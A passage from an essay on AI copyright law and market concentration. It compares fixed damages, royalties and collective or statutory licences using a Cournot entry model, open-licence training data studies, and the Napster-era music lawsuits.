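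According to the Authors Guild's (2026) account of their September motion, the book authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft accuse the two companies of pirating books and then "trading the books between them as currency". If that is true, the companies treated the books as valuable in dealings with each other while paying the authors nothing. The plaintiffs also have support from people who worry about corporate power. Hendrix lists briefs on their side from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz.

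Some smaller developers took the other side. Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, filed briefs backing OpenAI and Microsoft, as did Engine Advocacy, which represents start-ups. Their support is weak evidence against the claim that free copying mainly helps the largest companies, because a developer that has already trained on unlicensed works needs the same defence as OpenAI, whatever it thinks of OpenAI's market power. The briefs also may not reflect the interests of companies that do not exist yet.

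The FTC, the US competition regulator, made a related argument in comments to the Copyright Office in October 2023. It said that conduct "consistent with the copyright laws nevertheless may violate Section 5" of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". On this theory, a developer could win on fair use and then face a competition case over the same copying. Under a 2022 policy statement, the FTC could act without proving actual harm if the conduct was, for example, exploitative and tended to harm competition. *Generative AI*, by Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan, sets out the FTC's theory in order to reject it.

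The FTC was concerned that large technology firms could afford exclusive licences and could indemnify their customers, which means covering the customers' losses if a copyright owner sues. Both advantages depend largely on liability. Customers have little use for a copyright indemnity if the copying is lawful, and an exclusive licence is worth much less when competitors may copy the same material anyway. An exclusive licence to an archive behind a paywall would still be valuable, but on the whole the FTC's examples support the view that liability entrenches large developers.

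Stout and colleagues similarly argue that if fair use covers training, start-ups and established firms have equal legal access to the data. Equal access resolves the worry about exclusive licences but not the worry about the windfall, because a start-up with the same legal rights as Google still lacks Google's computers and customers.

Their discussion of *Ross* is more damaging to the idea that liability restrains powerful companies. They argue that if a dominant developer's exclusive licence is unfair, so is a dominant copyright owner's refusal to license. Under the FTC's logic, Thomson Reuters, one of two dominant legal research providers, could then have to license its headnotes to a competitor. They see this as a reason to reject the FTC's theory. In *Ross* itself, the start-up did the copying and the dominant company owned the copyright, so enforcing the copyright protected the dominant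 company.

Making a large defendant pay does not necessarily make the market less concentrated. If OpenAI and its smaller rivals all have to pay the same price for each work, authors will be better off, but OpenAI will have no more competitors than before. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) warns that a ruling for the New York Times could severely disrupt the AI industry's business models. That would hurt OpenAI and any competitor that had trained its models the same way.

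Liability can reduce concentration only if the leaders owe more, relative to their resources, than the companies trying to catch them. Damages for past piracy could have this effect if newcomers can get lawful data cheaply. Liability could also have this effect if courts focused on what models produce instead of what they learn from, as Stout and colleagues prefer. They favour this approach because judges already know how to compare works for similarity, and because the value of an output is easier to measure than the contribution of one book among billions of inputs. It would also spare newcomers a large bill before they had any customers, although they would still have to prevent infringing outputs.

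### Training on text that anyone may use

Newcomers could get the lawful data they need from bookshops. In *Bartz*, Anthropic had also bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals. Judge Alsup held that this was fair use because each digital copy replaced a paper one and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared the copies outside the company. Other courts may not accept training on such scans, so it is safer to train on works whose copyright has expired or whose owners have already given everyone permission to use them.

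Kandpal and colleagues tested how far a developer can get this way. They assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books, computer code and Wikipedia. They accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which ruled out the common licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

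Checking the licences took care, because people often repost protected works under open licences they have no right to grant. For video transcripts, Kandpal and colleagues chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of the web for Creative Commons markers, then manually checked the 1,000 sites with the most text. They concede that some unlicensed material may still have been included. Many open licences also require users to credit the author, but tracing a model's answer to the texts that influenced it is an unsolved research problem.

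They first compared datasets by training otherwise identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. On every benchmark, the model trained on their text beat the one trained on Common Corpus, the open dataset that Lemley and Noti-Victor considered inadequate. It also beat a model trained on the Pile on all but two benchmarks. The best model on most benchmarks was the one trained on FineWeb, a dataset of carefully filtered but unlicensed web pages.

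Models trained on the open text in the Common Pile did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge and noticeably worse on some tests of common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that this is because the text lacks relevant material. Performance on one of those common-sense tests, HellaSwag, depends heavily on writing such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile has little of.

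They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first used 1 trillion tokens. On more than half of the benchmarks, it beat models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, including Meta's first Llama model. It was especially good at writing code. The second used 2 trillion tokens and was competitive with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These results are strong evidence that a developer can train a useful model without unlicensed text, at least at that scale.

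But the Comma models are far from the frontier. The models they matched date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then. Kandpal and colleagues included Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as an example of current practice in 2025, and it beat both Comma models on most benchmarks. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 36 times as many as the first Comma model and 18 times as many as the second. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of using open text from the effect of using much less text and computing power.

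More computing power alone might not close the gap. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, and repetition on that scale probably brings diminishing returns. A better mix of sources and more openly licensed text would help, and Kandpal and colleagues recommend both. Open data makes it cheaper to train a competent model, but it gives newcomers no advantage at the frontier, because established developers can use the same free text and add licensed material to it.

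The supply looks worse for images, at least in LAION-5B. Shcherbakov and colleagues found that fewer than 0.01 percent of its 5.85 billion images, or fewer than 585,000, are clearly licensed for unrestricted use. They also found that filtering by licence made the remaining images much less representative of the whole dataset. A developer that obeyed copyright law this strictly could find it harder to meet rules against bias in AI systems.

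LAION-5B may exaggerate the shortage, though, because it wasn't built to find licensed work. CommonCanvas, a project that did look for such work, collected about 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, at least 120 times as many. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since many Creative Commons licences attach conditions, but they suggest that a developer can find far more usable material by looking for it than by filtering what it has already scraped.

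Shcherbakov and colleagues think an opt-out rule could be more practical than requiring permission in advance. Developers could use any image unless its creator objected, and the dataset would be less distorted. An opt-out rule would also let newcomers use most public material without finding and paying each owner. How much this helped them would depend on how many owners objected, and Kandpal and colleagues point to a sharp rise in websites blocking AI crawlers from the middle of 2023. Unless the rule also applied to copies made earlier, developers that had collected those pages before the blocks could keep using them, while newcomers could not use them at all.

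## How the form of payment changes who can enter

How developers pay for training data may affect market concentration more than whether they pay. A developer with $20 billion in sales would owe $1 billion under a charge of 5 percent of revenue, which is roughly comparable to a fixed bill of $1.5 billion. A developer with $120 million in sales would owe $6 million under the same charge but could not pay the fixed bill.

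### A model of entry

A standard economic model, which Augustin Cournot published in 1838, makes the difference precise. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price falls as total sales rise. Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold and a and b are constants. Suppose that serving one more customer costs nothing. A firm that sells q then earns q(a − bQ), and it expands until selling more would no longer raise its revenue:

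a − bQ − bq = 0

With n identical firms, Q = nq. Each firm therefore sells a/(b(n + 1)) at a price of a/(n + 1), and earns

revenue per firm = S/(n + 1)², where S = a²/b

S measures the size of the market, and is four times what a monopolist would earn. To enter, a firm must first spend F on computers, staff and everything else it needs. Firms keep entering as long as their revenue covers that cost, so the number of firms is the whole part of

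√(S/F) − 1

A fixed legal cost K raises the cost of entry from F to F + K. A royalty at rate r leaves each firm with a fraction 1 − r of its revenue, which has the same effect on entry as shrinking the market from S to (1 − r)S. The royalty doesn't change how much a firm wants to sell, because the quantity that maximises its revenue also maximises a fixed fraction of that revenue.

The table applies this to a frontier tier and a tier of smaller developers. The amounts are in billions of dollars and cover one generation of models, assumed to last a year. They are illustrative rather than estimates, although the $1.5 billion matches the *Bartz* settlement. The figures in brackets are the results before rounding down.

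| | Frontier developers (S = 500, F = 15) | Smaller developers (S = 3, F = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4 firms (4.77) | 4 firms (4.48) |
| Fixed cost of 1.5 | 4 firms (4.50) | No firms (0.37) |
| Fixed cost of 10 | 3 firms (3.47) | No firms |
| Royalty of 5 percent | 4 firms (4.63) | 4 firms (4.34) |

Only the ratio of S to F matters, and it starts at 30 or slightly more in both tiers. A 5 percent royalty cuts the ratio by 5 percent in each tier. A fixed cost of $1.5 billion raises a frontier developer's cost of entry by a tenth but multiplies a smaller developer's by 16.

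The frontier tier keeps its fourth firm until the fixed cost passes $5 billion. The smaller tier loses its fourth firm at a fixed cost of $20 million and its last at $650 million. The tiers differ much less under a royalty. The frontier tier keeps all its firms up to a rate of 25 percent, and the smaller tier does so up to about 17 percent.

A high enough royalty can still leave only one firm in each tier. The model gives this result at 75 percent, slightly more than Spotify paid according to Tang's figures.

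Assuming that serving customers costs nothing also makes royalties look less burdensome than they are. AI companies pay for computing power each time someone uses a model. If a developer spends 80 cents of each revenue dollar on serving its users, a 5 percent royalty on revenue takes a quarter of what is left. A royalty on profit would avoid this, but companies can move profit between subsidiaries more easily than they can hide sales.

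### Damages counted per work

Statutory damages in the United States, which run from $750 to $150,000 per work, act as a fixed cost because they depend on how many works a developer copied, not on how much it sold. A small developer could reduce them by copying fewer books, but it would then have less to train on.

The cost of tracing owners does not grow with the developer's business, and neither does a flat licence fee. Other payments do grow with it, much as a royalty does. One is an award of the profits that an infringer made from the work, which US law lets the owner claim in addition to actual losses. Another is a fee for each page that a chatbot fetches to answer a question.

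The model assumes that every firm faces the same entry cost, K. This is wrong for damages over past copying, because a newcomer that buys its data doesn't owe them. A company that has already spent its entry cost will stay in the market after losing a lawsuit if it can pay the judgment and still expects its future revenue to exceed its future costs.

Liability can also reduce the number of firms without adding to the costs of those that remain. Suppose the four frontier firms have settled their cases and one then fails for some other reason. A replacement could expect to earn $20 billion and spend $15 billion before legal costs, so it would enter only if its legal costs were below $5 billion. Otherwise, the three remaining firms would share the market.

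### Uncertain damages and limited liability

A developer rarely knows its legal bill in advance, and it can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance of having to pay $10 billion in damages. If it has $50 billion in assets, its expected cost is $1 billion, or 2 percent of its assets. If it has only $200 million, its expected cost is $20 million. That is 10 percent of its assets, but far less than the $1 billion it would face if it had to pay in full.

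Limited liability considerably changes the results for the smaller tier. If a single ruling has a probability *p* of bankrupting every firm in the tier, each firm's expected revenue falls by a fraction *p*, just as it would under a royalty at that rate. Even when *p* is 50 percent, two of the four smaller developers remain in the model, whereas none remained when a $1.5 billion bill was certain.

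A start-up with few assets has less reason than a rich company to buy licences, because someone else bears most of the loss if it is caught using unlicensed data. Uncertain damages may therefore encourage the richest developers to buy licences and the poorest to risk training without them.

Investors may still refuse to fund the start-up. Limited liability protects a company while it is poor, but venture investors make most of their money from the few companies that become valuable. Suppose a fund backs ten developers, nine fail, and one becomes worth $5 billion. Rights holders have little reason to sue the nine that failed, but a $1.5 billion judgment against the tenth would take 30 percent of the fund's return.

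The start-up also has to pay its lawyers long before any judgment, and Ross blamed that cost for its closure. Selling the company is harder too, because a buyer that merges with it takes on its liabilities and, unlike the start-up, can pay them. Investors may also worry about being sued themselves, as Napster's investors were.

The model assumes that a 10 percent risk is known exactly, but investors don't know the risk that precisely. More newcomers could therefore enter if they faced a moderate price fixed in advance than if they faced a lower expected cost with a small chance of ruin.

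### Peukert's statutory licence

Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, proposes a blanket statutory licence that would let developers train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee, without each owner's consent. A body like the US Copyright Royalty Board, which already sets some music royalties, would review the fee periodically, and existing collecting societies would pass the money on to owners. Larger AI companies would pay a larger share of the total.

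Peukert's case for paying creators concerns future works, since payment may affect how many people produce new books and pictures but cannot add to those that already exist. AI models need new material because old data loses value, sometimes very quickly. In a field experiment by Peukert and colleagues, personalised news recommendations no longer brought extra clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what each user had read. News is an extreme case, and what a language model learns about grammar stays useful for much longer.

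Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament, put the argument into a model. The value of AI to its users is

A = θ(σ) × D × μᵐ

Here D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The function θ reduces the value of AI when that share is small or unrepresentative. The term μ is the ratio of the supply of new works to the amount needed to replace what goes out of date, capped at 1, and m is how much freshness matters. A royalty on AI sales pays creators to produce more, which raises μ. Once μ reaches 1, a higher royalty raises prices without improving quality. The best royalty is therefore the smallest one that keeps the stock fresh.

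Peukert then estimated total welfare under different rules by adding the benefits to users, AI firms and creators and subtracting the costs of administration and of producing the extra works.

| Rule | Total welfare per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best royalty | $98.8 billion |
| Voluntary licensing with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free use, with no right to opt out | $79.8 billion |
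| Free use unless the owner opts out | $73.9 billion |

The opt-out rule ranks last because it reduces the supply of data without paying anyone to create more. But Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert thought this rule could be more practical than asking permission in advance, so its ranking depends heavily on which alternatives it is compared with.

In this model, users receive $96.7 billion of the benefit from the statutory licence. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but the additional work costs them almost as much, leaving them $3 million better off. Under voluntary licensing they would gain $32.2 billion, so a creators' organisation could accept the model and still oppose its conclusion.

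The best royalty in this calibration seems to be high, though Peukert calls it "modest". In the model, AI firms' profit is their sales minus the royalty, so if they keep about $2.3 billion and creators get about $2.2 billion, the royalty is roughly half of sales. In the Cournot model, a 50 percent royalty would leave three frontier developers and two smaller ones, instead of four of each.

The rate is high because the calibration assumes that AI firms sell very little compared with the benefit their users receive. The four frontier firms in the Cournot example have combined sales of $80 billion, so a rate of only 3 percent would cover the same royalties plus administrative costs, about $2.4 billion. As AI revenue grows, the licence becomes easier for newcomers to afford, unless the cost of sustaining new work grows just as fast. Peukert presents the figures to illustrate the mechanism, not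 as policy advice.

The two models also differ in who pays. In Peukert's model, AI firms raise their prices and consumers bear most of the cost. In the Cournot model, serving customers costs nothing, so the royalty comes entirely out of the firms' revenue unless one of them leaves the market. With real computing costs, firms would probably pass part of the royalty on to consumers.

Peukert finds that a royalty does more harm in a concentrated market, and so wants strong competition enforcement alongside the licence. This finding makes the licence less attractive as a remedy for a market that has already concentrated. The case for introducing it is stronger early on, before individual deals have determined who can get which data.

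### Piano rolls and cable television

Congress has used compulsory licences before, the first of them to prevent a monopoly. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll, the perforated paper that operates a player piano, was not a copy of the sheet music. Congress wanted composers to be paid for such recordings. But the Aeolian Company, a leading maker of player pianos, had already signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers, so a new exclusive right could have given Aeolian control of much of the market.

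The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers the right to control recordings of their songs, but once a composer had allowed one recording, any manufacturer could make its own for two cents a copy. Because the payment rose with sales, a small company that sold 1,000 piano rolls of a song owed $20. Aeolian's contracts could not stop competitors from recording the songs.

Congress also created a statutory licence for cable television in 1976, after the Supreme Court had twice held that cable systems could retransmit broadcasts without infringing copyright. The licence let cable systems carry broadcast programmes without negotiating with every copyright owner. Most systems paid fees based on their receipts from subscribers, and small ones got cheaper terms.

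These licences are good evidence that a regulated price can pay owners and still let newcomers in, but weaker evidence that one would be practical for AI. Piano roll makers knew which songs they were selling, and cable operators knew which stations they carried, but nobody can yet trace a chatbot's answer to particular works.

A lawsuit settlement can give one company rights that a statutory licence would also offer its competitors. After authors and publishers sued Google over its book scanning, the parties proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell subscriptions to the scanned books unless their owners opted out. Google would have paid $60 per book and 63 percent of the revenue to a registry for copyright owners. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because only Google would have gained rights to millions of unclaimed books.

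### Collective licensing

Owners can also organise a collective licence themselves, without a price set by law. The Copyright Clearance Center, which has long licensed photocopying to companies, now offers one for AI training. Its *AI Systems Training License* (2026) is voluntary for owners and non-exclusive, so a publisher can join and still make its own deals.

Gervais and Finlay (2026) argue in *Collective Management* that collective licensing bodies are uniquely equipped to help copyright owners earn money from their rights. The Copyright Clearance Center, which published the paper, would benefit if developers agreed. Still, a single seller could spare a newcomer hundreds of negotiations. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make voluntary collective licences easier to arrange, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026).

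Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, is much more doubtful. Her July 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* assesses whether collective licensing could work for AI training, including schemes in which the law requires payment or puts a levy on commercial models. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to that issue, reports that she emphasises prohibitive transaction costs. Large publishers may be able to negotiate licences, but individual authors cannot afford to, and a collective scheme is unlikely to reach them without some intervention.

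Samuelson explained the practical problems in more detail at a conference in Colorado in November 2025. The slides list the difficulty of establishing who owns the rights and a lack of infrastructure. Outside music, the United States has few organisations that could collect and distribute the money. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) probably lacks the rights to license at the necessary scale, and it doesn't hold the data. Developers deal directly with publishers partly because publishers can supply clean files as well as permission.

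The owners would also need an exemption from antitrust law to agree on prices together. A body that represents nearly all owners has great power over what developers pay, which is why ASCAP has operated under a court-supervised antitrust settlement since 1941. A non-exclusive licence limits that power because a developer can try to get a better price from an individual publisher, although small developers are the least able to do so.

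Samuelson expects that the cost of running the system "would likely swamp payouts". If it collected $4 billion a year for five billion works, the average work would earn 80 cents a year before expenses, and finding its owner could easily cost more.

A voluntary licensing body could start by covering only professional publishers. This would be cheaper, but a developer could still face claims from everyone else. ICLE, an American research centre that generally favours light regulation, also raises this problem of incomplete coverage. A licence for some works has value, but a newcomer still wouldn't know its total cost.

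Extended collective licensing, which began in the Nordic countries, is meant to close this gap. If a body represents enough copyright owners in a field, the law lets its licence cover the others unless they opt out. Wolters Kluwer describes this as an awkward fit with European law, which already lets commercial developers copy lawfully accessible material for data mining unless the owner objects. Unless the EU changed that rule, an extended licence would apply only to works whose owners had opted out of data mining, and those owners could opt out of the licence too. A licence for training copies would also not settle who is liable when the model reproduces a memorised passage.

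Even a complete collective licence might not help newcomers. If the licensing body charged every developer the same annual fee, the fee would be another fixed cost, and in the Cournot example a fee above $20 million would drive at least one firm out of the smaller tier. Charging a share of revenue instead would be much easier on newcomers.

### Relief for smaller developers

A percentage royalty already charges small developers less, but lawmakers could go further. Malone and Pasquale's *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* proposes a separate right over using works for machine learning, under which large companies would pay more and start-ups proportionally less.

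Legal relief for small developers can discourage them from growing if it ends abruptly. If a developer owes nothing until its sales reach $100 million and then faces a legal cost of $1.5 billion, growing from $99 million to $101 million would add far more in costs than in sales. The developer might do better to sell itself to a company that already pays. Tang identified this problem in Europe's lighter rules for new platforms.

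An allowance avoids the cliff. If every developer paid a 5 percent royalty only on sales above $100 million, the smaller developers in the Cournot example, which each have $120 million in sales, would each owe $1 million instead of $6 million. Each frontier developer would save $5 million on a bill of $1 billion. Creators would receive about 1 percent less in royalties.

This kind of relief would do little to increase the number of frontier developers, because in the example they need $15 billion to enter and can't stay under any sensible threshold for long. It could help indirectly by letting small companies survive until they can raise more money. It would also protect researchers and makers of specialised models, who may never have much revenue.

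Samuelson thinks non-profit researchers have a stronger fair use defence than companies, but fears that courts will overlook them because nearly all the defendants are large commercial firms with no reason to draw the distinction. Peukert would let non-commercial researchers use data freely and charge a levy if someone later sells a product based on their work. This would need careful policing, because a company could otherwise pay a university to train its model and then claim that the product made little use of the research.

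### Whether payment protects creators' sales

Paying creators for training data may not keep them in the market for their work, even if it keeps newcomers in the AI market. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside an image generator trained on them.

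The model has two creators, one of whom produces better work. Customers differ in taste, and each can buy from either creator, use the AI or buy nothing. The AI can match a customer's taste exactly, and its quality depends on whose work the platform trained it on. The platform sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI output. Creators bear a cost for staying on the platform and take their training data with them if they leave.

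Luo and colleagues compared two rules. In the first, creators who use the platform must allow training on their work and receive nothing for it. In the second, they can refuse, and those who agree split part of the AI revenue. The customer shares below follow from the paper's formulas and illustrative parameter values.

| | Weaker creator | Stronger creator | AI | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
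| Before AI | 12.5% | 42.5% | – | 45% |
| AI, no payment for training | 4.9% | 34.9% | 60.2% | 0% |
| AI, payment for training | 0% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 0% |

AI output has the same quality and price under both rules, and the difference comes from the price of the creators' own work. Without payment for training, the weaker creator stays only if they sell enough pictures. The platform would lose valuable data if that creator left, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough to preserve those sales. When the platform pays for training, the AI revenue is enough to keep the creator, so the platform can raise the price of human work and send more customers to the AI.

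Both creators are better off. In the example, the weaker one earns almost fifteen times as much as before, and the stronger one about two and a half times as much. Customers are worse off because they pay more for human work or switch to AI output priced at the most they are willing to pay. Total welfare rises because more customers get pictures that suit them exactly. The platform may gain or lose, depending on how much it would otherwise have to give up to keep the creators.

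The result holds if the AI takes moderate effort to use, but if it takes enough additional effort, the weaker creator regains some sales. Dividing the money according to each creator's contribution to quality doesn't change the result either, provided their data are equally useful. If the weaker creator's data add very little, though, that creator's share may be too small to keep them on the platform.

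The mechanism applies much less directly to a frontier developer. OpenAI does not set the price of novels, and a novelist cannot withdraw a book from a model that has already learned from it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that perpetual rights to old data would weaken the effect. Their economic model also has only one platform, so it cannot show how payment affects entry by competing developers. But it shows that a policy can raise creators' incomes while moving most purchases from them to an AI company.

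Peukert wants royalties from a statutory licence to sustain the supply of new work, but a creator who earns money from an old catalogue might have little reason to add to it. Luo and colleagues leave open whether royalties would have this effect. Royalties would do more for the supply of data if they rewarded new contributions, but that is harder to administer than paying every owner an equal share.

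Stronger individual rights may not solve the problem. In the model in *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026), such rights weaken the incentive to create good work. The paper proposes an intermediary to handle the data instead.

### Objections to prices set by law

Many copyright owners object to losing the right to refuse under a compulsory scheme. An author may not want to help build a competitor at any price, and a newspaper may want to choose which developers can use its archive. Hugh Stephens, a commentator who supports stronger copyright, compares such a scheme to paying farmers for stolen crops at a price the government sets. *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training* (Stephens, 2026) argues that the threat of a lawsuit makes developers negotiate. This is probably true of some deals, but the threat is hardest on the developers with the least money for lawyers.

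International law may also limit a compulsory licence. The Berne Convention allows exceptions to the right of reproduction only in certain special cases, and only if they do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. If selling training rights becomes a normal way to earn money from a book, a government will find it harder to justify replacing that market with a compulsory licence.

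Developers have the opposite objection. If training is fair use, a statutory royalty would charge them for something they can already do lawfully without paying. Their support would depend on how likely they think they are to lose in court. A developer facing a serious risk of ruin might willingly accept a royalty of 3 percent of revenue.

Smith (2025), in *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, would leave more time for private deals because no standard licence suits every kind of content yet. Fagan (2026) would use a standardised, non-exclusive licence only as a fallback, and asks when the loss of content becomes serious enough to damage AI models. Waiting would give a regulator more prices to learn from, but these would come mostly from deals between large companies and could be a poor guide to what a newcomer can pay.

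A regulator can also get the price wrong and fail to correct it. Congress kept the two-cent rate for recordings until the 1976 act, even though consumer prices had risen more than sixfold by then, and songwriters bore the loss. An AI royalty set as a percentage would at least keep up with inflation, but the right percentage could change quickly as models improve and data ages.

Deciding which revenue the percentage should apply to is even harder. A company that sells only access to a chatbot has obvious AI revenue, but Google also uses AI to answer search queries, and Meta can use it to sell advertising or give its models away. A royalty on all their revenue would charge them for many things that have nothing to do with training data. A royalty on direct sales of AI alone would let them earn money from their models in other ways and pay little, which could favour technology conglomerates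 over specialist developers even if everyone faced the same percentage.

Until the end of 2015, small American internet radio stations could pay statutory royalties as a share of their revenue. The Copyright Royalty Board's new rates then charged for each song played to each listener, whatever the station earned. Live365, one of Tang's examples, which hosted thousands of small stations, lost its investors and closed within weeks.

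## What happened in digital music after Napster and Grokster

Internet radio was a small part of a much larger fight over online music. From 1999, record companies sued many of the firms that let people get music online, and later some of their investors. These lawsuits are the closest precedent for the AI cases because new technology companies faced statutory damages on a huge number of works while the law was unsettled. Enough time has also passed to see which companies survived.

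### Napster and MP3.com

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers. Its software sent the names of each user's music files to Napster's servers, which combined them into a searchable index. When someone searched for a song, the servers sent that person's computer the location of a copy, and the file passed directly between the two users without Napster ever storing it. According to the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), as much as 87 percent of the files available may have been copyrighted.

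On 26 July 2000 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop helping its users copy the record companies' songs. *Napster Continues Online* (Cabrera Blázquez, 2000) reported that the appeals court suspended the order on 28 July, the day it was due to take effect. In February 2001 the appeals court upheld most of the order and rejected Napster's argument that its users were making fair use of the music by sampling songs before buying them or by copying music they already owned. Napster tried to filter out infringing files, but Patel wanted the filter to catch all of them. The company stopped file transfers in July 2001 and went bankrupt the next year.

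MP3.com is a better comparison for AI developers because it did the copying itself. It bought tens of thousands of CDs and copied them onto its servers so customers who already owned a CD could listen to it on any computer. In 2000, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York rejected its fair use defence, even though the company had paid for the discs.

The damages then depended on what counted as a work. The record companies wanted an award for every song, but Rakoff (2000) counted each CD as one work. If each CD had ten songs, this cut the number of awards by 90%. The same rule, which treats a compilation as a single work, could reduce the number of works for which news publishers can claim damages from OpenAI.

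In September 2000 Judge Rakoff set the damages for Universal, the largest label, at $25,000 per CD, a sixth of the maximum. MP3.com admitted to copying 4,740 Universal CDs, which would have cost it $118.5 million, according to Streaming Media's *Judge Rules For Universal Against MP3.com*. Universal put the number at 10,000, which would have raised the total to $250 million. Rakoff also wanted to deter other companies, saying that the prospect of huge profits online would tempt them to break the law if he set the damages too low, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

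The other four major labels had already settled with MP3.com for about $20 million each. Universal settled in November for $53.4 million, Pinsent Masons reported, less than half the lower figure. It also got the right to buy up to 5 percent of MP3.com's shares, according to the music trade site Hits Daily Double. The five settlements totaled about $133 million.

In May 2001 Vivendi, Universal's parent company, agreed to buy MP3.com for $372 million (CNN Money's *Vivendi embraces old foe* (2001)). It had agreed to buy another online music company, Emusic, for $24 million the month before (Stereophile's *Vivendi Universal Will Buy MP3.com*). Universal, the plaintiff that had held out longest, came to own MP3.com after the lawsuit had taken a large share of the company's value.

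### The labels' services and Napster's investors

When Napster closed in the summer of 2001, the labels had not yet authorised any company to sell downloads from a broad selection of their music. Two subscription services launched that December. Sony and Universal owned Pressplay, while Warner, BMG, EMI and the software company RealNetworks owned MusicNet.

Neither MusicNet nor Pressplay had music from all five major labels. MusicNet's subscribers could stream songs or download them to one computer, but they couldn't copy them to a CD or a portable player. Pressplay allowed a limited number of such copies, and only on its more expensive plans. Few people were interested in either service.

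US antitrust officials investigated whether the labels were using these joint ventures to coordinate licence terms or to hold back online music. The Department of Justice's *Statement by Assistant Attorney General R. Hewitt Pate* (2003) announced that they had found no evidence of harm. Both services had been poor at first, which gave some support to the suspicion, but they had since improved, and by then at least five companies sold downloads from all the major labels. Sony and Universal had sold Pressplay to Roxio, a software company that had bought the Napster name and used it for the relaunched service.

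Some customers made a similar complaint in court. In 2010 an appeals court revived their claim that the labels had conspired to fix prices and restrict online music, as Loeb & Loeb's *Starr, et al. v. Sony BMG Music Entertainment, et al* (2010) explains. The court decided only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed.

Record companies and music publishers also sued Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had invested in Napster, and Bertelsmann, BMG's German owner, which had lent Napster money. The parties settled in 2006 and 2007, more than five years after the service closed, so no court gave a final answer on whether financing Napster had made the two companies liable for its users' copying. Other investors therefore had to guess how much risk they faced.

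### Grokster, iTunes and Spotify

Many of Napster's users moved to services with no central index. Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that searched other users' computers directly, so the companies couldn't see which files people copied. Two lower courts held that this protected them from liability, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* on 27 June 2005. It held that a company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if the product also has lawful uses.

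The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relied heavily on the companies' own conduct. Both had tried to attract former Napster users and had made no attempt to filter out copyrighted files. They also sold advertising, so they earned more as people copied more. Grokster closed that November.

The *Grokster* ruling still helps technology companies that can show they didn't aim to promote infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). The decision doesn't protect a developer that is itself accused of copying books.

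Apple opened its iTunes store in April 2003 and sold 10 billion downloads over the next seven years, according to Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012). Apple also sold the iPods people played the songs on, so it didn't need to earn much from the music. The labels got no share of the company, and one label head told Trapital, a music business newsletter, that "we should have had a stake in it".

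The major labels did not repeat the mistake with Spotify, which launched in Sweden in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. They took a combined stake of 18 percent in return for their music. A company can give equity even when it has no money. In the Cournot model, the stake would work much like an 18 percent royalty, which is just enough to push out one of the four smaller developers but none of the frontier ones.

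Other start-ups had to pay in cash, and some paid the labels advances of $10 million or $20 million, according to TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation*. An advance is a fixed cost, and $20 million is about the most that the smaller tier of developers in the model can bear without losing a firm. Those developers already need $100 million to enter, far more than most music start-ups ever raised.

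### Carrier's interviews

The main evidence that the lawsuits kept companies out of digital music is *Copyright and innovation* (Carrier, 2012), a study by Michael Carrier, who made the case about AI monopolies with Derek Slater. Carrier interviewed 31 founders and executives from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. They included Hilary Rosen, who had run the labels' trade association, the RIAA; Michael Robertson, who founded MP3.com; and a former chief executive of Napster. Carrier named his interviewees but did not say which of them he was quoting.

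Carrier concluded that the Napster decision reduced innovation and turned digital music into a venture capital "wasteland". Geist (2012), in *Copyright and Innovation*, lists the five losses that he attributes to the decision and the lawsuits around it:

- **Innovation.** Lawsuits closed some new services, and others never started. One founder described his company as "Spotify five years ago" and said that its efforts to follow the law had only led to a lawsuit against him personally.
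- **Venture capital.** Investors avoided any company that the labels might sue, which led to what Carrier calls a "lost decade".
- **Markets.** The labels kept selling whole albums on CD to people who often wanted one song, and missed new ways of selling music.
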